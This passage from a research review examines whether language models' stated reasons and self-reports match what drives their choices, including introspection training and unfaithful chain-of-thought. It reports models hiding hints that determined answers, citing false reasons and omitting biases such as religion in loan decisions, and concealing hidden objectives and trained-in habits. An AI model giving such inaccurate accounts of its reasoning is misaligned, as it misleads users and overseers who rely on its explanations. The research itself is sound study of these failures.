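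Atkinson and colleagues measured how well the fitted weights matched the planted ones and how well the reports matched the fitted weights. They call the second measure "faithfulness", but it measures only whether a report is accurate, not whether it is grounded.

Before training, every model except the smallest gave reports that were more accurate than chance, perhaps because common sense shaped both their choices and their reports. Training on the random characters soon taught all the models to choose well, with a correlation of about 0.9 between fitted and planted weights. But their reports became less accurate, and only the 32-billion-parameter model's reports began to recover.

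The models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters ended with negative correlations, so they tended to report disliking attributes they favoured in their choices. Common sense or random guessing should give a correlation near zero when the weights are random. A clearly negative correlation suggests that something the models had learned about the characters pushed the reports in the wrong direction. Atkinson and colleagues can't explain why this happened.

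They then tried 15 combinations of training settings on the largest model and kept the one with the best average of the two measures. After 1,000 training steps, the model's fitted weights had a correlation of 0.82 with the planted ones, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the fitted weights. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model's choices had improved slightly and its reports had improved much more, although it was never trained on reports.

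This took far more data than the 5,000 different choices on which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o. Each step covers 32 choices, so the model had trained on about 96,000 by the later checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training).

The delay may also be specific to this family of models. Atkinson and colleagues trained two of Google's Gemma 4 models and again found accurate reports only in the larger, 31-billion-parameter model. In those runs, the reports either improved along with the choices or stayed inaccurate. The delay also depended on how the researchers asked for the reports. When they let the Qwen model write out its reasoning before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, although they tested this in only one training run.

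### Where the model stores what it has learned

A language model processes text through its layers in order, so an early layer can't use what a later one computes. Atkinson and colleagues suspected that this explained the difference between the two checkpoints. If the model stores Macbeth's preferences in a late layer, they can still affect the choice between A and B, but the parts of the network that put preferences into words may come too early to use them.

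The researchers tested this by removing the adapter from more and more of the model's 64 layers and measuring how its choices and reports changed. In the later checkpoint, whose reports were accurate, the important layers came five or six layers earlier than in the other checkpoint. This fits the explanation, but the later checkpoint was also trained for three times as long, which could have moved the preferences for an unrelated reason.

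A second experiment directly controlled which layers were trained. When the researchers trained an adapter on all 40 layers of Qwen3's 14-billion-parameter model, its reports were inaccurate. When they trained an adapter on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the reports were much more accurate, and the model's choices still had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the planted weights.

Training fewer layers also means training fewer parameters, which might have caused the improvement. To test this, the researchers left the early layers fixed and trained the later ones instead. The accuracy of the reports was then around zero or negative, however many layers they trained. At least in this model, then, which layers are trained affects whether it can describe its preferences.

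### Comparing the parts used for choosing and reporting

If a report is grounded, the model should use some of the same internal parts to choose and to report. To look for this overlap, Atkinson and colleagues trained further small adapters in pairs, one on the early checkpoint, which reports inaccurately, and one on the late checkpoint, which reports accurately. Both adapters in a pair learned one new character from the same examples. The researchers kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the late checkpoint reported its weights accurately.

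They then used *attribution patching* to estimate how much each part of a small adapter mattered. They turned the adapter up gradually from zero to full strength and calculated how much each part contributed to the change in the model's answers. They did this once for choices and once for reports, which gave two lists of importance scores for each adapter.

The similarity between the two lists is 1 if the parts have the same relative importance for both tasks, and 0 if no part is important for both. Suppose an adapter has three parts, with importance scores of 3, 1 and 0 for choosing. If the scores for reporting are 2, 1 and 0, the similarity is 0.99. If they are 0, 1 and 3, it is 0.10.

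The average similarity was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate models, layer 38 mattered most for both choosing and reporting. In the inaccurate ones, layer 38 mattered most for reporting but layer 49 mattered most for choosing, which is too late to affect what happened at layer 38.

Importance scores are only estimates, so the researchers also tested the parts' effects directly. They ranked an adapter's parts by importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to restore the same share of the effect.

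This comparison doesn't require anyone to read the reports, so it would work even if the model wrote them in a code. That could be useful when a model describes something that people can't check. But the scores of the two groups overlap, and a model with a similarity of 0.15 could easily belong to either. Atkinson and colleagues accept that their method distinguishes groups, not individual models.

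An accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", meaning its reports are right but come from some other source. The test can't confirm this, because nobody knows independently which accurate reports are grounded.

Another problem is that all the accurate models were built on one checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones on another, so the difference in similarity could reflect some other effect of the longer training. Atkinson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing 100 characters within the early checkpoint, which described some characters much better than others. Similarity tended to be higher for the characters it described better, but the correlation was only 0.20 (95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.38).

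Even a large overlap wouldn't prove that a report depends on the weights, because the same part of a network can hold both the process that makes choices and a stored description of that process. A direct test would change the internal state that acts as the weight and check whether the report changes to match. The experiments also covered only choices based on weighted sums of five listed attributes, not rules with cutoffs or interactions between attributes.

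### Training reports to follow an internal state

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, tested this directly on much simpler states than value weights. They trained small language models to report, for example, how strongly one artificial neuron had responded to a word. An added output layer gave the report as a number rather than a sentence. A neuron's response is easy to measure and overwrite, so the researchers could check whether the report changed with it.

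After ordinary training on correct answers, the models were accurate on text they hadn't seen. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's response with another value, the models' reports often didn't match the new value. For neurons in late layers, the reports were usually no better than chance. The models had apparently learned to predict the response from other information. For instance, if a neuron usually responds to place names, a model can predict a strong response whenever it reads "Paris", without using the neuron.

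Tang and colleagues then changed the training by replacing the neuron's response with a random value in some examples and rewarding the model for reporting that value. A model can't predict a random value from the text, so it has to learn to use the neuron. After this training, its reports followed the overwritten values much better and stayed about as accurate on natural ones. The advantage over ordinary training was largest on unfamiliar material such as Bengali text, which supports Morris and Plunkett's view that grounded reports generalise better to new situations.

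This result is a reason for caution about introspection training, because Plunkett and colleagues also rewarded correct answers without changing the internal state during training. The rise from 0.54 to 0.74 could therefore have come from better use of a bypass. To apply Tang and colleagues' remedy, researchers would first have to find the state that acts as the weight on ceiling height, which may be spread over many neurons. They would probably have to do this for every attribute they care about, because the improved reports didn't extend to neurons or layers left out of training.

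### Adapters that make models describe their habits

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single adapter that makes many models describe what they have learned. They first gave each of several hundred copies of a language model a known habit, then trained the adapter across all the copies to make each one state its habit. With the adapter attached, a model with an unfamiliar habit can often describe that habit.

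Ninety-eight of the copies followed simple rules, such as always buying the cheapest home. Such a rule is like a list of weights with all the weight on one attribute. The researchers edited the training answers to remove any mention of the rule, much as Plunkett and colleagues kept the weights out of their examples. But the adapter produces sentences, not numbers, and the grading was too lenient for judging reports of weights. For a model that gives very long answers, the grading instructions count "I have issues with response length" as correct. By that standard, "ceiling height matters to me" would be correct whether the model favours low ceilings or high ones.

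The method is useful for finding hidden habits. In a test on 56 models trained to have a worrying habit and not to admit it, an AI investigator using the adapter identified the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next best tool. However, the adapter makes models claim habits they don't have, often ones from its own training examples. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that it produces introspection in the strict sense.

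In their experiments, an adapter confined to one layer worked best around the middle of the network and worse in later layers. The researchers suggest that it has to act before certain later parts of the network run. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small adapter in one place is enough to make a model describe its learned behaviour, but the internal patterns responsible are specific to one subject. A model that can describe how it chooses flats may therefore be unable to describe how it chooses loans.

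One model that Shenoy and colleagues examined had learned 52 habits that a reward model mistakenly scored highly. Its hidden objective was to get those high scores. It disclosed 16 of the habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never disclosed the objective that explained them.

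## Do a language model's stated reasons match what drives its ordinary choices?

People who want to know why a language model picked one option over another usually ask it. Nobody has planted weights in such a model, so researchers have no known weights to check its stated reasons against. They have to infer what drove the choice from the model's other choices, or change part of the prompt and see whether the model chooses differently.

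### The named attribute and the fitted driver

Freedman and Toni gave language models made-up choices between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, rated low, medium or high. For drugs, these were efficacy, safety, durability and adherence. Each option beat the other on at least one attribute, so there was always a trade-off. In the drug choices, they told the models only to pick the drug that would best improve patients' outcomes over five years, not how much each attribute mattered.

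The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in a "thinking" and a "non-thinking" setting. A model had to answer in one line with its choice and then the most important attribute, such as "A. Safety." The researchers presented each pair in four versions, varying the order of the attributes and which option came first, and collected three answers to each version. For every combination of model, setting and theme, they fitted weights to the choices on 400 pairs and used the weights to predict the choices on 100 new pairs.

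The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the new choices, compared with 69.2% for equal weights, so the models weighted some attributes more than others. The driver of a choice is the attribute whose contribution most favoured the predicted option. The models named the driver only 61.0% of the time, ranging from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano choosing software without thinking to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with thinking.

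Asking differently didn't help. In fresh conversations, the models scored how decisive each attribute was from 0 to 1. Among the attributes that differed between the options, the one with the highest score matched the driver 61.3% of the time.

Freedman and Toni also checked whether the models were naming attributes at random by replacing the drugs' durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named these irrelevant attributes in at most 0.3% of answers, and the fitted weights made them the driver in at most 1.6%. The stated reasons are therefore not arbitrary. But common sense is enough to guess that a label's border doesn't matter, so this result is weak evidence that the models know their own priorities.

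### Is the report wrong, or the fit?

The driver is calculated from fitted weights, so some mismatches come from errors in the fit. The weights predicted the wrong choice 19.6% of the time, and in those cases the driver is an attribute that favours the option the model rejected. Suppose a model picks drug A for its efficacy, but the weights predicted B because B is safer. The model's answer then counts as a mismatch even if it is accurate. If the models always named an attribute that favoured their own choice, all the matches came from the other 80.4% of cases, and the match rate there was about 76%. On that assumption, failed predictions account for about half of all mismatches.

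A further experiment avoided this problem by defining the driver as the attribute that most favoured the option the model actually chose. The models compared cybersecurity plans for a hospital, described by six attributes. GPT-5-mini named the driver 64.4% of the time and Qwen3-14B 56.0%, so correct predictions alone don't make stated reasons match the drivers, although a list of six attributes also leaves more room for error.

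Close calls account for more of the disagreement. When efficacy and safety contribute almost equally, a small error in the weights can change which one comes first. Freedman and Toni sorted the answers by the gap between the two largest contributions to the chosen option. The answers did not match the fit 42.0% of the time in the quarter with the smallest gaps, compared with 11.0% in the quarter with the largest.

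The weighted sum might also be the wrong formula. Freedman and Toni tried a second one, in which a difference of two levels didn't have to count twice as much as a difference of one. A third used the model's past choices for the same combination of differences, which allows for interactions between attributes. The named attribute matched the driver 60% to 61% of the time under all three, and the third formula gave the same driver as the first in 93% of cases. A bad formula is therefore unlikely to explain most of the mismatch. But the third formula is a weak check on interactions. There are 464 possible combinations and only 400 training pairs, so it often has to use the second formula's predictions.

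None of these formulas can account for reasons that vary from one answer to the next. Two answers about the same pair of options agreed on the choice 73.3% of the time and on the named attribute 62.4% of the time. Perhaps a model gives safety more weight when safety comes first in the table. "Safety" would then be the correct reason for that answer, but the fit averages over all the versions and might still identify efficacy as the driver.

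The removal tests provide better evidence because they check whether the model's choice changes. Freedman and Toni took 314 answers in which the named attribute and the driver differed, drawn from three combinations of model and theme. They either deleted one of the two attributes from the prompt or set it to "medium" for both options, then asked the model again.

| Change to the prompt | Choice changed after altering the fitted driver | Choice changed after altering the named attribute |
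|---|---|---|
| Attribute deleted | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Attribute set to "medium" for both | 59.6% | 30.6% |

Some of these choices would have changed anyway, since the models are inconsistent, but that should affect both columns about equally. When the attribute with the largest weight differs from the one the model names, the choice more often depends on the one with the largest weight. The named attribute usually wasn't made up, though, since changing it altered the choice about a third of the time. As with the tenant who used a cutoff, the tests don't show whether the models weigh the attributes against each other.

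So the true rate of mistaken reports is probably well below the 39% implied by the headline figure, but it isn't zero. Freedman and Toni conclude that the models act as if they had local priorities but have only a limited ability to put them into words.

### Values in general and choices in particular

Other researchers compare the principles a model endorses in general, its *stated preferences*, with its choices in specific situations, its *revealed preferences*. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They asked each question in ten wordings and then gave the model related scenarios. They measured the difference between how often the model picks a principle in general and how often it follows that principle in the scenarios, a difference that averaged 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1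 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

A model's answer to a general question can differ from its choice in a specific scenario without being inconsistent. In one scenario, a self-driving car can save five pedestrians by hitting two others. A model that would sacrifice one person to save five could consistently refuse to sacrifice two. Another general question asks whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. The matching scenario gives the model the role of Peter, who earns $80,000, and asks whether Peter prefers Veronica, who earns more, or Flora, who is more attractive. The model could sincerely answer that most people put looks first and still have Peter choose Veronica.

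The size of the gap also depends on which answers the researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They asked each model directly which of two values it puts first, then gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which values conflict. They compared the two resulting rankings of the values using a rank correlation.

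When the models had to pick a side every time, the correlation between the two rankings for Llama-3.1-405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the direct questions. The models chose these options for at least 48% of the direct questions, and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking. Much of the apparent gap therefore came from forcing the model to choose between values when it had no settled preference.

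Allowing the same neutral answers in the dilemmas had the opposite effect. The correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they declined to take a side so often that the few remaining choices barely determined a ranking. A model with a correlation of 0.7 may therefore express no firm priorities in most dilemmas when it is allowed to answer neutrally.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking in its instructions before the dilemmas. A few models then followed their ranking more closely, but many, including all the Claude models, followed it less closely.

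### Reasoning written to fit the answer

A one-word reason like "safety" leaves out most of what went into a decision. Many language models also write out their reasoning in steps before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Readers can easily mistake this text for a record of the decision. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, classified 1,000 recent papers on the technique and estimated that 21.7% make central claims that depend on the text reflecting what the model computes.

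Asking a model for its reasons can change its decision. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports a housing experiment in which between a fifth and more than a third of the main choices changed when a rationale was requested before the answer. A developer who adds "explain your reasoning first" may therefore get an explanation of a choice the model would not otherwise have made.

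A model's answer can also be settled before the model writes its reasoning, even when the reasoning appears first. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) calls such reasoning post hoc and tests for it by cutting the reasoning off partway and asking for the answer. If the answer is the same as with the full reasoning, the missing steps made no difference to it.

Such reasoning may still be true. A tenant might choose a flat within seconds and then correctly explain that they chose it because it was quiet. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removed one object from each of several thousand photographs and measured how much the models' answer probabilities changed. Explanations written after the answer were more likely than reasoning written before it to mention the objects that mattered.

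The best-known evidence of false reasoning comes from experiments with hints. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often chose B for new questions, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%. Their stated reasoning supported the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

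In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They put an answer in the prompt as a hint and looked at cases where the model adopted it. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the figure for the same research under 20%. By either account, the models usually did not mention a hint that had determined their answer.

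Barez and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers could see how a hint worked. A prompt contained a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that used the number 0.8 to reach 4. An analysis of its internal states showed that it had started from 4 and worked backwards to find a number that would lead there.

### Contradictions without a hint

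Few users plant answers in their prompts, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for the same problem in ordinary questions (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025). They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer should be yes. They asked each of 15 models every question ten times.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it often answered no again, because places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other. Each argument sounds reasonable alone, but the first implies that the answer to the second question is yes.

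The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did at least 50 percentage points better on one question than on the other, and if the errors fitted a general bias towards yes or no on that kind of question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49%, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. Some pairs met the criteria by chance. When the researchers collected more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, about 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the criteria.

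The researchers favour the explanation that the models reached an answer first and then produced arguments for it, partly because they could detect some of the leaning in the models' internal states before the reasoning began. But the wording of a question might instead affect which facts a model recalls, and those facts might then determine the answer. The researchers say they haven't established the direction of cause.

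### Attributes that never appear among the reasons

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) studied decisions about people, which are much closer to a value-weight model than the contradictory geography questions are. They asked seven language models to screen job candidates and decide whether to approve loans and admit students. A program suggested attributes that might matter, added each one to an application or removed it, and recorded whether the decision changed. It flagged attributes that had a statistically significant effect but that the model cited as a reason in no more than 30% of the decisions that changed.

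Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one example, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as too high in one version of the application and acceptable in the other. In the hiring task, QwQ-32B accepted candidates 4.0 percentage points more often when their applications showed better Spanish, but rarely gave this as a reason. The other six models cited Spanish too often for the program to flag it.

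The effects are small, so religion did not change the decision for most applicants. When it did, the stated reason did not mention religion.

### Steps that change nothing

Even a reader who sees every step can't easily tell which ones mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped a model after each step of its reasoning, let it finish from there 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote, in almost the same words, that it might have made a mistake. The first instance had no effect, but the second led it to find a real error and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models that saw only the text were poor at picking out the steps that mattered, especially when the final answer was correct.

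The researchers then gave Qwen3-1.7B moral questions with and without a hint. At least one reasoning step changed the probability of an answer by more than 10 percentage points in 58% of responses without the hint, but in only 15% with it. When given the hint, the model agreed with it 95% of the time. So for most hinted questions, the answer was practically fixed before the reasoning started, whether or not the text mentioned the hint.

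Qwen3-1.7B is a very small model, and a step can matter even when it has no measured effect. If a model would work out the same sum on every attempt, writing the sum down doesn't raise the probability of the answer, even though the answer depends on the sum.

### Leaving out a cause and giving a false one

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can omit a hint and still be right about everything it mentions. They first reproduced the standard result with three small models, whose reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. They then replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had helped produce those answers.

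They also found that hints can act partly through the reasoning. Suppose a prompt includes a professor's preference for answer C, and the model then recalls three facts that support C. Those facts do lead it to C, and the text reports them correctly, but it doesn't explain why the model recalled them and not the ones that support B. The same may happen in the loan decisions if the applicant's religion affects how the model describes the debt and that description affects the decision.

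Zaman and Srivastava sampled many explanations for each question to find out whether models could mention the hint at all. With the professor's hint, one model had a probability of almost 0.9 of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The other two stayed below 0.5, and extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in the prompt's formatting. But a user normally reads only one explanation, so if a model mentions the hint once in 16 attempts, the user will usually not see it mentioned.

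*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that when a model leaves the hint out of its explanation, the process that writes the explanation may not have used the hint, or may have used it without naming it. The text looks the same in both cases, so researchers can't distinguish them by collecting more transcripts and have to examine the model's internal computation.

### Explanations that help an observer predict

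All these experiments test for failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead measured how much an observer learns from a model's explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of people and asked for a judgment, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a case that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it.

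The measure is the share of the observers' errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. The average gain was highest for predictions about diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit (6.0%).

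Some explanations made observers' predictions worse. In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it avoids taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, again killing the men. The victims' sex therefore seems to have mattered more to its choice than the principle it gave.

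Larger models don't always explain themselves better. Mayne and colleagues found that gains rose with size among small models but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision would change, and found that larger models succeeded more often. Guiding the models with rationales made the edits shorter and closer to what people would choose, but worse at changing the decision, so a prompt can make a model's stated reasons more convincing while making them less accurate.

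An explanation might also help simply because it is sensible. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from another family.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
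| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The advantage is small, though, because another model's explanation provides 88% to 95% of the same gain. A well-informed outsider could therefore have told the observers most of what they learned. The people who watched someone else choose between homes did fairly well for the same reason.

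### How both findings can be true

In experiments with hints, researchers select the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer, then check whether its explanation mentions the hint. Mayne and colleagues average over ordinary cases in which the main influences are visible features such as age and chest pain. A model can correctly describe how these features influence its answers and still fail to mention a hint that changed one.

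In the loan decisions, an explanation that omits an influence may still predict most outcomes. Suppose a model's explanation is that it relies mainly on debt and income. Anyone can use that to help predict its decisions, and an omitted influence that raises approvals by 3.7 percentage points will make only a small share of the predictions wrong. A bank that wants a rough idea of how the model behaves could reasonably use the explanation. But the same explanation would mislead an applicant whose refusal depended on religion, or a regulator looking for discrimination.

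Freedman and Toni's results are consistent with this. When one attribute clearly dominated a choice, their models usually identified it, and such reports would help an observer. The models did much worse on close calls, where a small influence is most likely to determine the choice.

A developer can treat a stated reason as a prediction and test it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that does this for odd behaviour in real conversations. In one case, 26 of 30 answers from Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. To test whether the names "max" and "min" had misled the model, the program changed them to "a" and "b". The mistake then occurred in only one of 30 answers.

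The researchers also gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal states, including a natural language autoencoder, and asked it to predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. The agent did no better with the tools than with the conversation alone. The autoencoder's descriptions often included both the cause and the behaviour, but causally linked them in only 0.6% of the cases where the cause did lead to the behaviour.

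Training models on the results of such experiments worked better. They became much better at predicting whether a given edit would change their answer, including in tests with hints that the training had not covered. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results. Such explanations would be more useful than predictions, because a developer with access to the model can run an edited prompt to see its effect, but needs some idea of which edit to try.

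## Does showing people the weights help them understand or correct the agent?

A developer who trusts a list of weights might show it to users. For example, a rental website that chooses a flat for a tenant could print its weights next to the result. This might help the tenant predict which flat the website will choose next, notice when it is about to choose a bad one, or change a weight to improve its choices. Or it might only make the tenant feel that they understand the website. People call all of these effects "transparency", but a display can have one without the others.

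### Predicting what the model will do

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression model. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or all eight of the listed attributes. For ordinary apartments, its predictions were the same in every group, so any difference in people's behaviour came from what they were shown.

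In the first two experiments, participants guessed each prediction before they saw it. Those who could see two weights guessed best, but those who could see eight guessed worst, even compared with those who saw none.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of readable models by hand and to say how an output would change if the input changed slightly. Here too, people were less accurate when the models required more arithmetic operations.

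An agent that plans ahead is harder to predict than a price formula. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that people who know all of a robot's weights may still be unable to work out the best plan under them. They propose four tests of understanding, in which people describe the robot's priorities in their own words, pick the relevant attributes from a list and weight them, choose the best of several routes, and draw the best route themselves. The score for the last test is the reward for the person's route divided by the reward for the best one.

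*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) used tests of this kind to compare several types of explanation. Showing people the reward function directly worked well, whether it had few attributes or many. But functions with more attributes were harder to understand, and explanations that gave full or nearly full information came with a higher mental workload. When there were many attributes, grouping them into broader concepts reduced the workload and helped understanding more than any other method except showing the function directly.

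Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generate such groupings automatically by maximising

I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

X is the attributes of a situation, Y is its reward and Z is the group the display puts it in. The first term measures how much information the group gives about the reward, and the second measures how much it keeps about the attributes, both in bits. A display that sorts flats into two equally common groups keeps one bit, while one with eight equally common groups keeps three. Raising β produces coarser groups.

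In experiments on two tasks, moving around a grid and collecting coloured samples, displays that kept more detail came with a higher workload. Displays that represented the rewards more accurately gave people better knowledge of the attributes and weights in both tasks, but improved their understanding of the resulting behaviour only in the grid task. The sample-collection task had more complicated diagrams.

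*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) also found that knowing an agent's weights was distinct from knowing its behaviour. A statistical analysis of people's scores found two components of agreement between a person and an agent: how closely their attributes and weights matched, and how closely their choices of action matched. A passenger could therefore know that a car gives speed a weight of 0.6 and safety 0.4 and still not know which road it will take.

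### Reading an agent's priorities from bars

Reward decomposition shows how much of each type of reward the agent expects from an action, which is closer to the decision than the weights are. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* displayed these amounts as coloured bars. In a driving simulation with 127 participants and a Pacman game with 159, people had to say which of two rewards mattered more to an agent, or whether it was indifferent. Those who saw the bars did significantly better in both studies.

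The bars helped even when two priorities had similar weights. One driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Of the participants who watched videos without bars, 18% or 26% ranked these two correctly, depending on how the researchers selected the scenes. With bars, the figures were 44% and 55%. Guessing among the three answers would give about 33%. The groups with bars saw still pictures instead of videos, so the bars may not account for the whole difference.

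Pacman also shows why the weights alone would have misled people. One agent mostly went after ordinary pills because the maze contains so many of them, even though each earned only 1 point, compared with 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost. Its weights were 1 for every type of reward, which made it look as if it had no priorities. The bars add up the rewards the agent expects to collect, so they can reflect how common the pills are.

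Adding examples of behaviour can help further. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) showed people what happened after the agent's chosen action beside what would have happened after its second-best action. In one study, 90 people each saw one type of explanation, and in another, 50 people saw every type. In both studies, people identified the agent's priorities better with the bars and the comparisons together than with either alone.

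More information can also make predictions worse. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested 124 people on an agent playing a strategy game. One group saw reward bars, one saw maps of the parts of the screen the agent was responding to, one saw both and one saw neither. Only the group that saw both described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. In a longer account of this research, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues add that the combination required disproportionate mental effort. In some situations, the group that saw both was the worst at predicting the agent's next action.

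### Spotting mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether visible weights help people notice a bad prediction. Their price model didn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so they included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its predicted price.

In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than those who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. But participants had just guessed what the model would predict, and those who could see the weights might have stayed close to their own high guesses.

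In the third experiment, people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. Visible weights then made no significant difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues removed this first step, and visible weights again made people worse at correcting mistakes, except among those who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This supports the idea that people had overlooked the layout. Designers could warn users about unusual cases or ask for their own judgment before showing them the model.

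The weights were still useful to the researchers, who used the model's figure of $350,000 per bathroom to work out which apartments it would overprice. Someone looking for faults in a model can learn a lot from its weights. The participants were instead pricing one apartment after another, and they were members of the public rather than estate agents or programmers.

Explanations can help ordinary users find a different kind of mistake, in which an agent follows the wrong priorities. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation* gave 99 people a price list for a robot's delivery route, such as $1 for each second of travel, and asked them whether the robot's route was the best at those prices. Everyone saw the route's travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. Half also saw up to three alternative routes and what the robot would gain and lose by taking each one.

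In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, showing people alternative routes multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8. When the robot's priorities didn't match the price list, the fitted results imply that a typical participant would notice about 44% of the time without the alternatives and 75% with them. The program had already computed the alternatives, so participants only had to compare totals rather than work out a new route from a list of weights. The researchers also supplied the priorities, so the task didn't test whether people could judge a route by their own.

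### Turning inferred weights into statements people can edit

If the tenant notices that a weight is wrong, the website can let them change it. This is difficult when a program describes options by thousands of unnamed numbers. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' system, a language model turns the text about each option into 4,096 numbers. To find a few attributes that people can read, the system takes these steps:

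1. A second language model reads 100 pairs of options and writes five reasons for choosing each side.
2. It groups the reasons into themes, then condenses the themes into ten attributes. Each has a name and a description of its low and high ends. The attributes for films include humour, action and emotional depth, while those for moral dilemmas include privacy and social harmony.
3. It compares options in pairs and judges which has more of each attribute. A Bradley–Terry model turns these judgments into attribute scores.
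4. A regression finds the combination of the 4,096 numbers that best matches the scores on each attribute.

The program can then describe any pair of options by ten differences instead of 4,096, and fit one weight per difference for a particular person.

After each choice, the system showed participants three statements about attributes on which the two options differed strongly, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group could approve or remove each statement, while another could choose one of five levels for it, ranging from "prefer to skip" to "love" for films.

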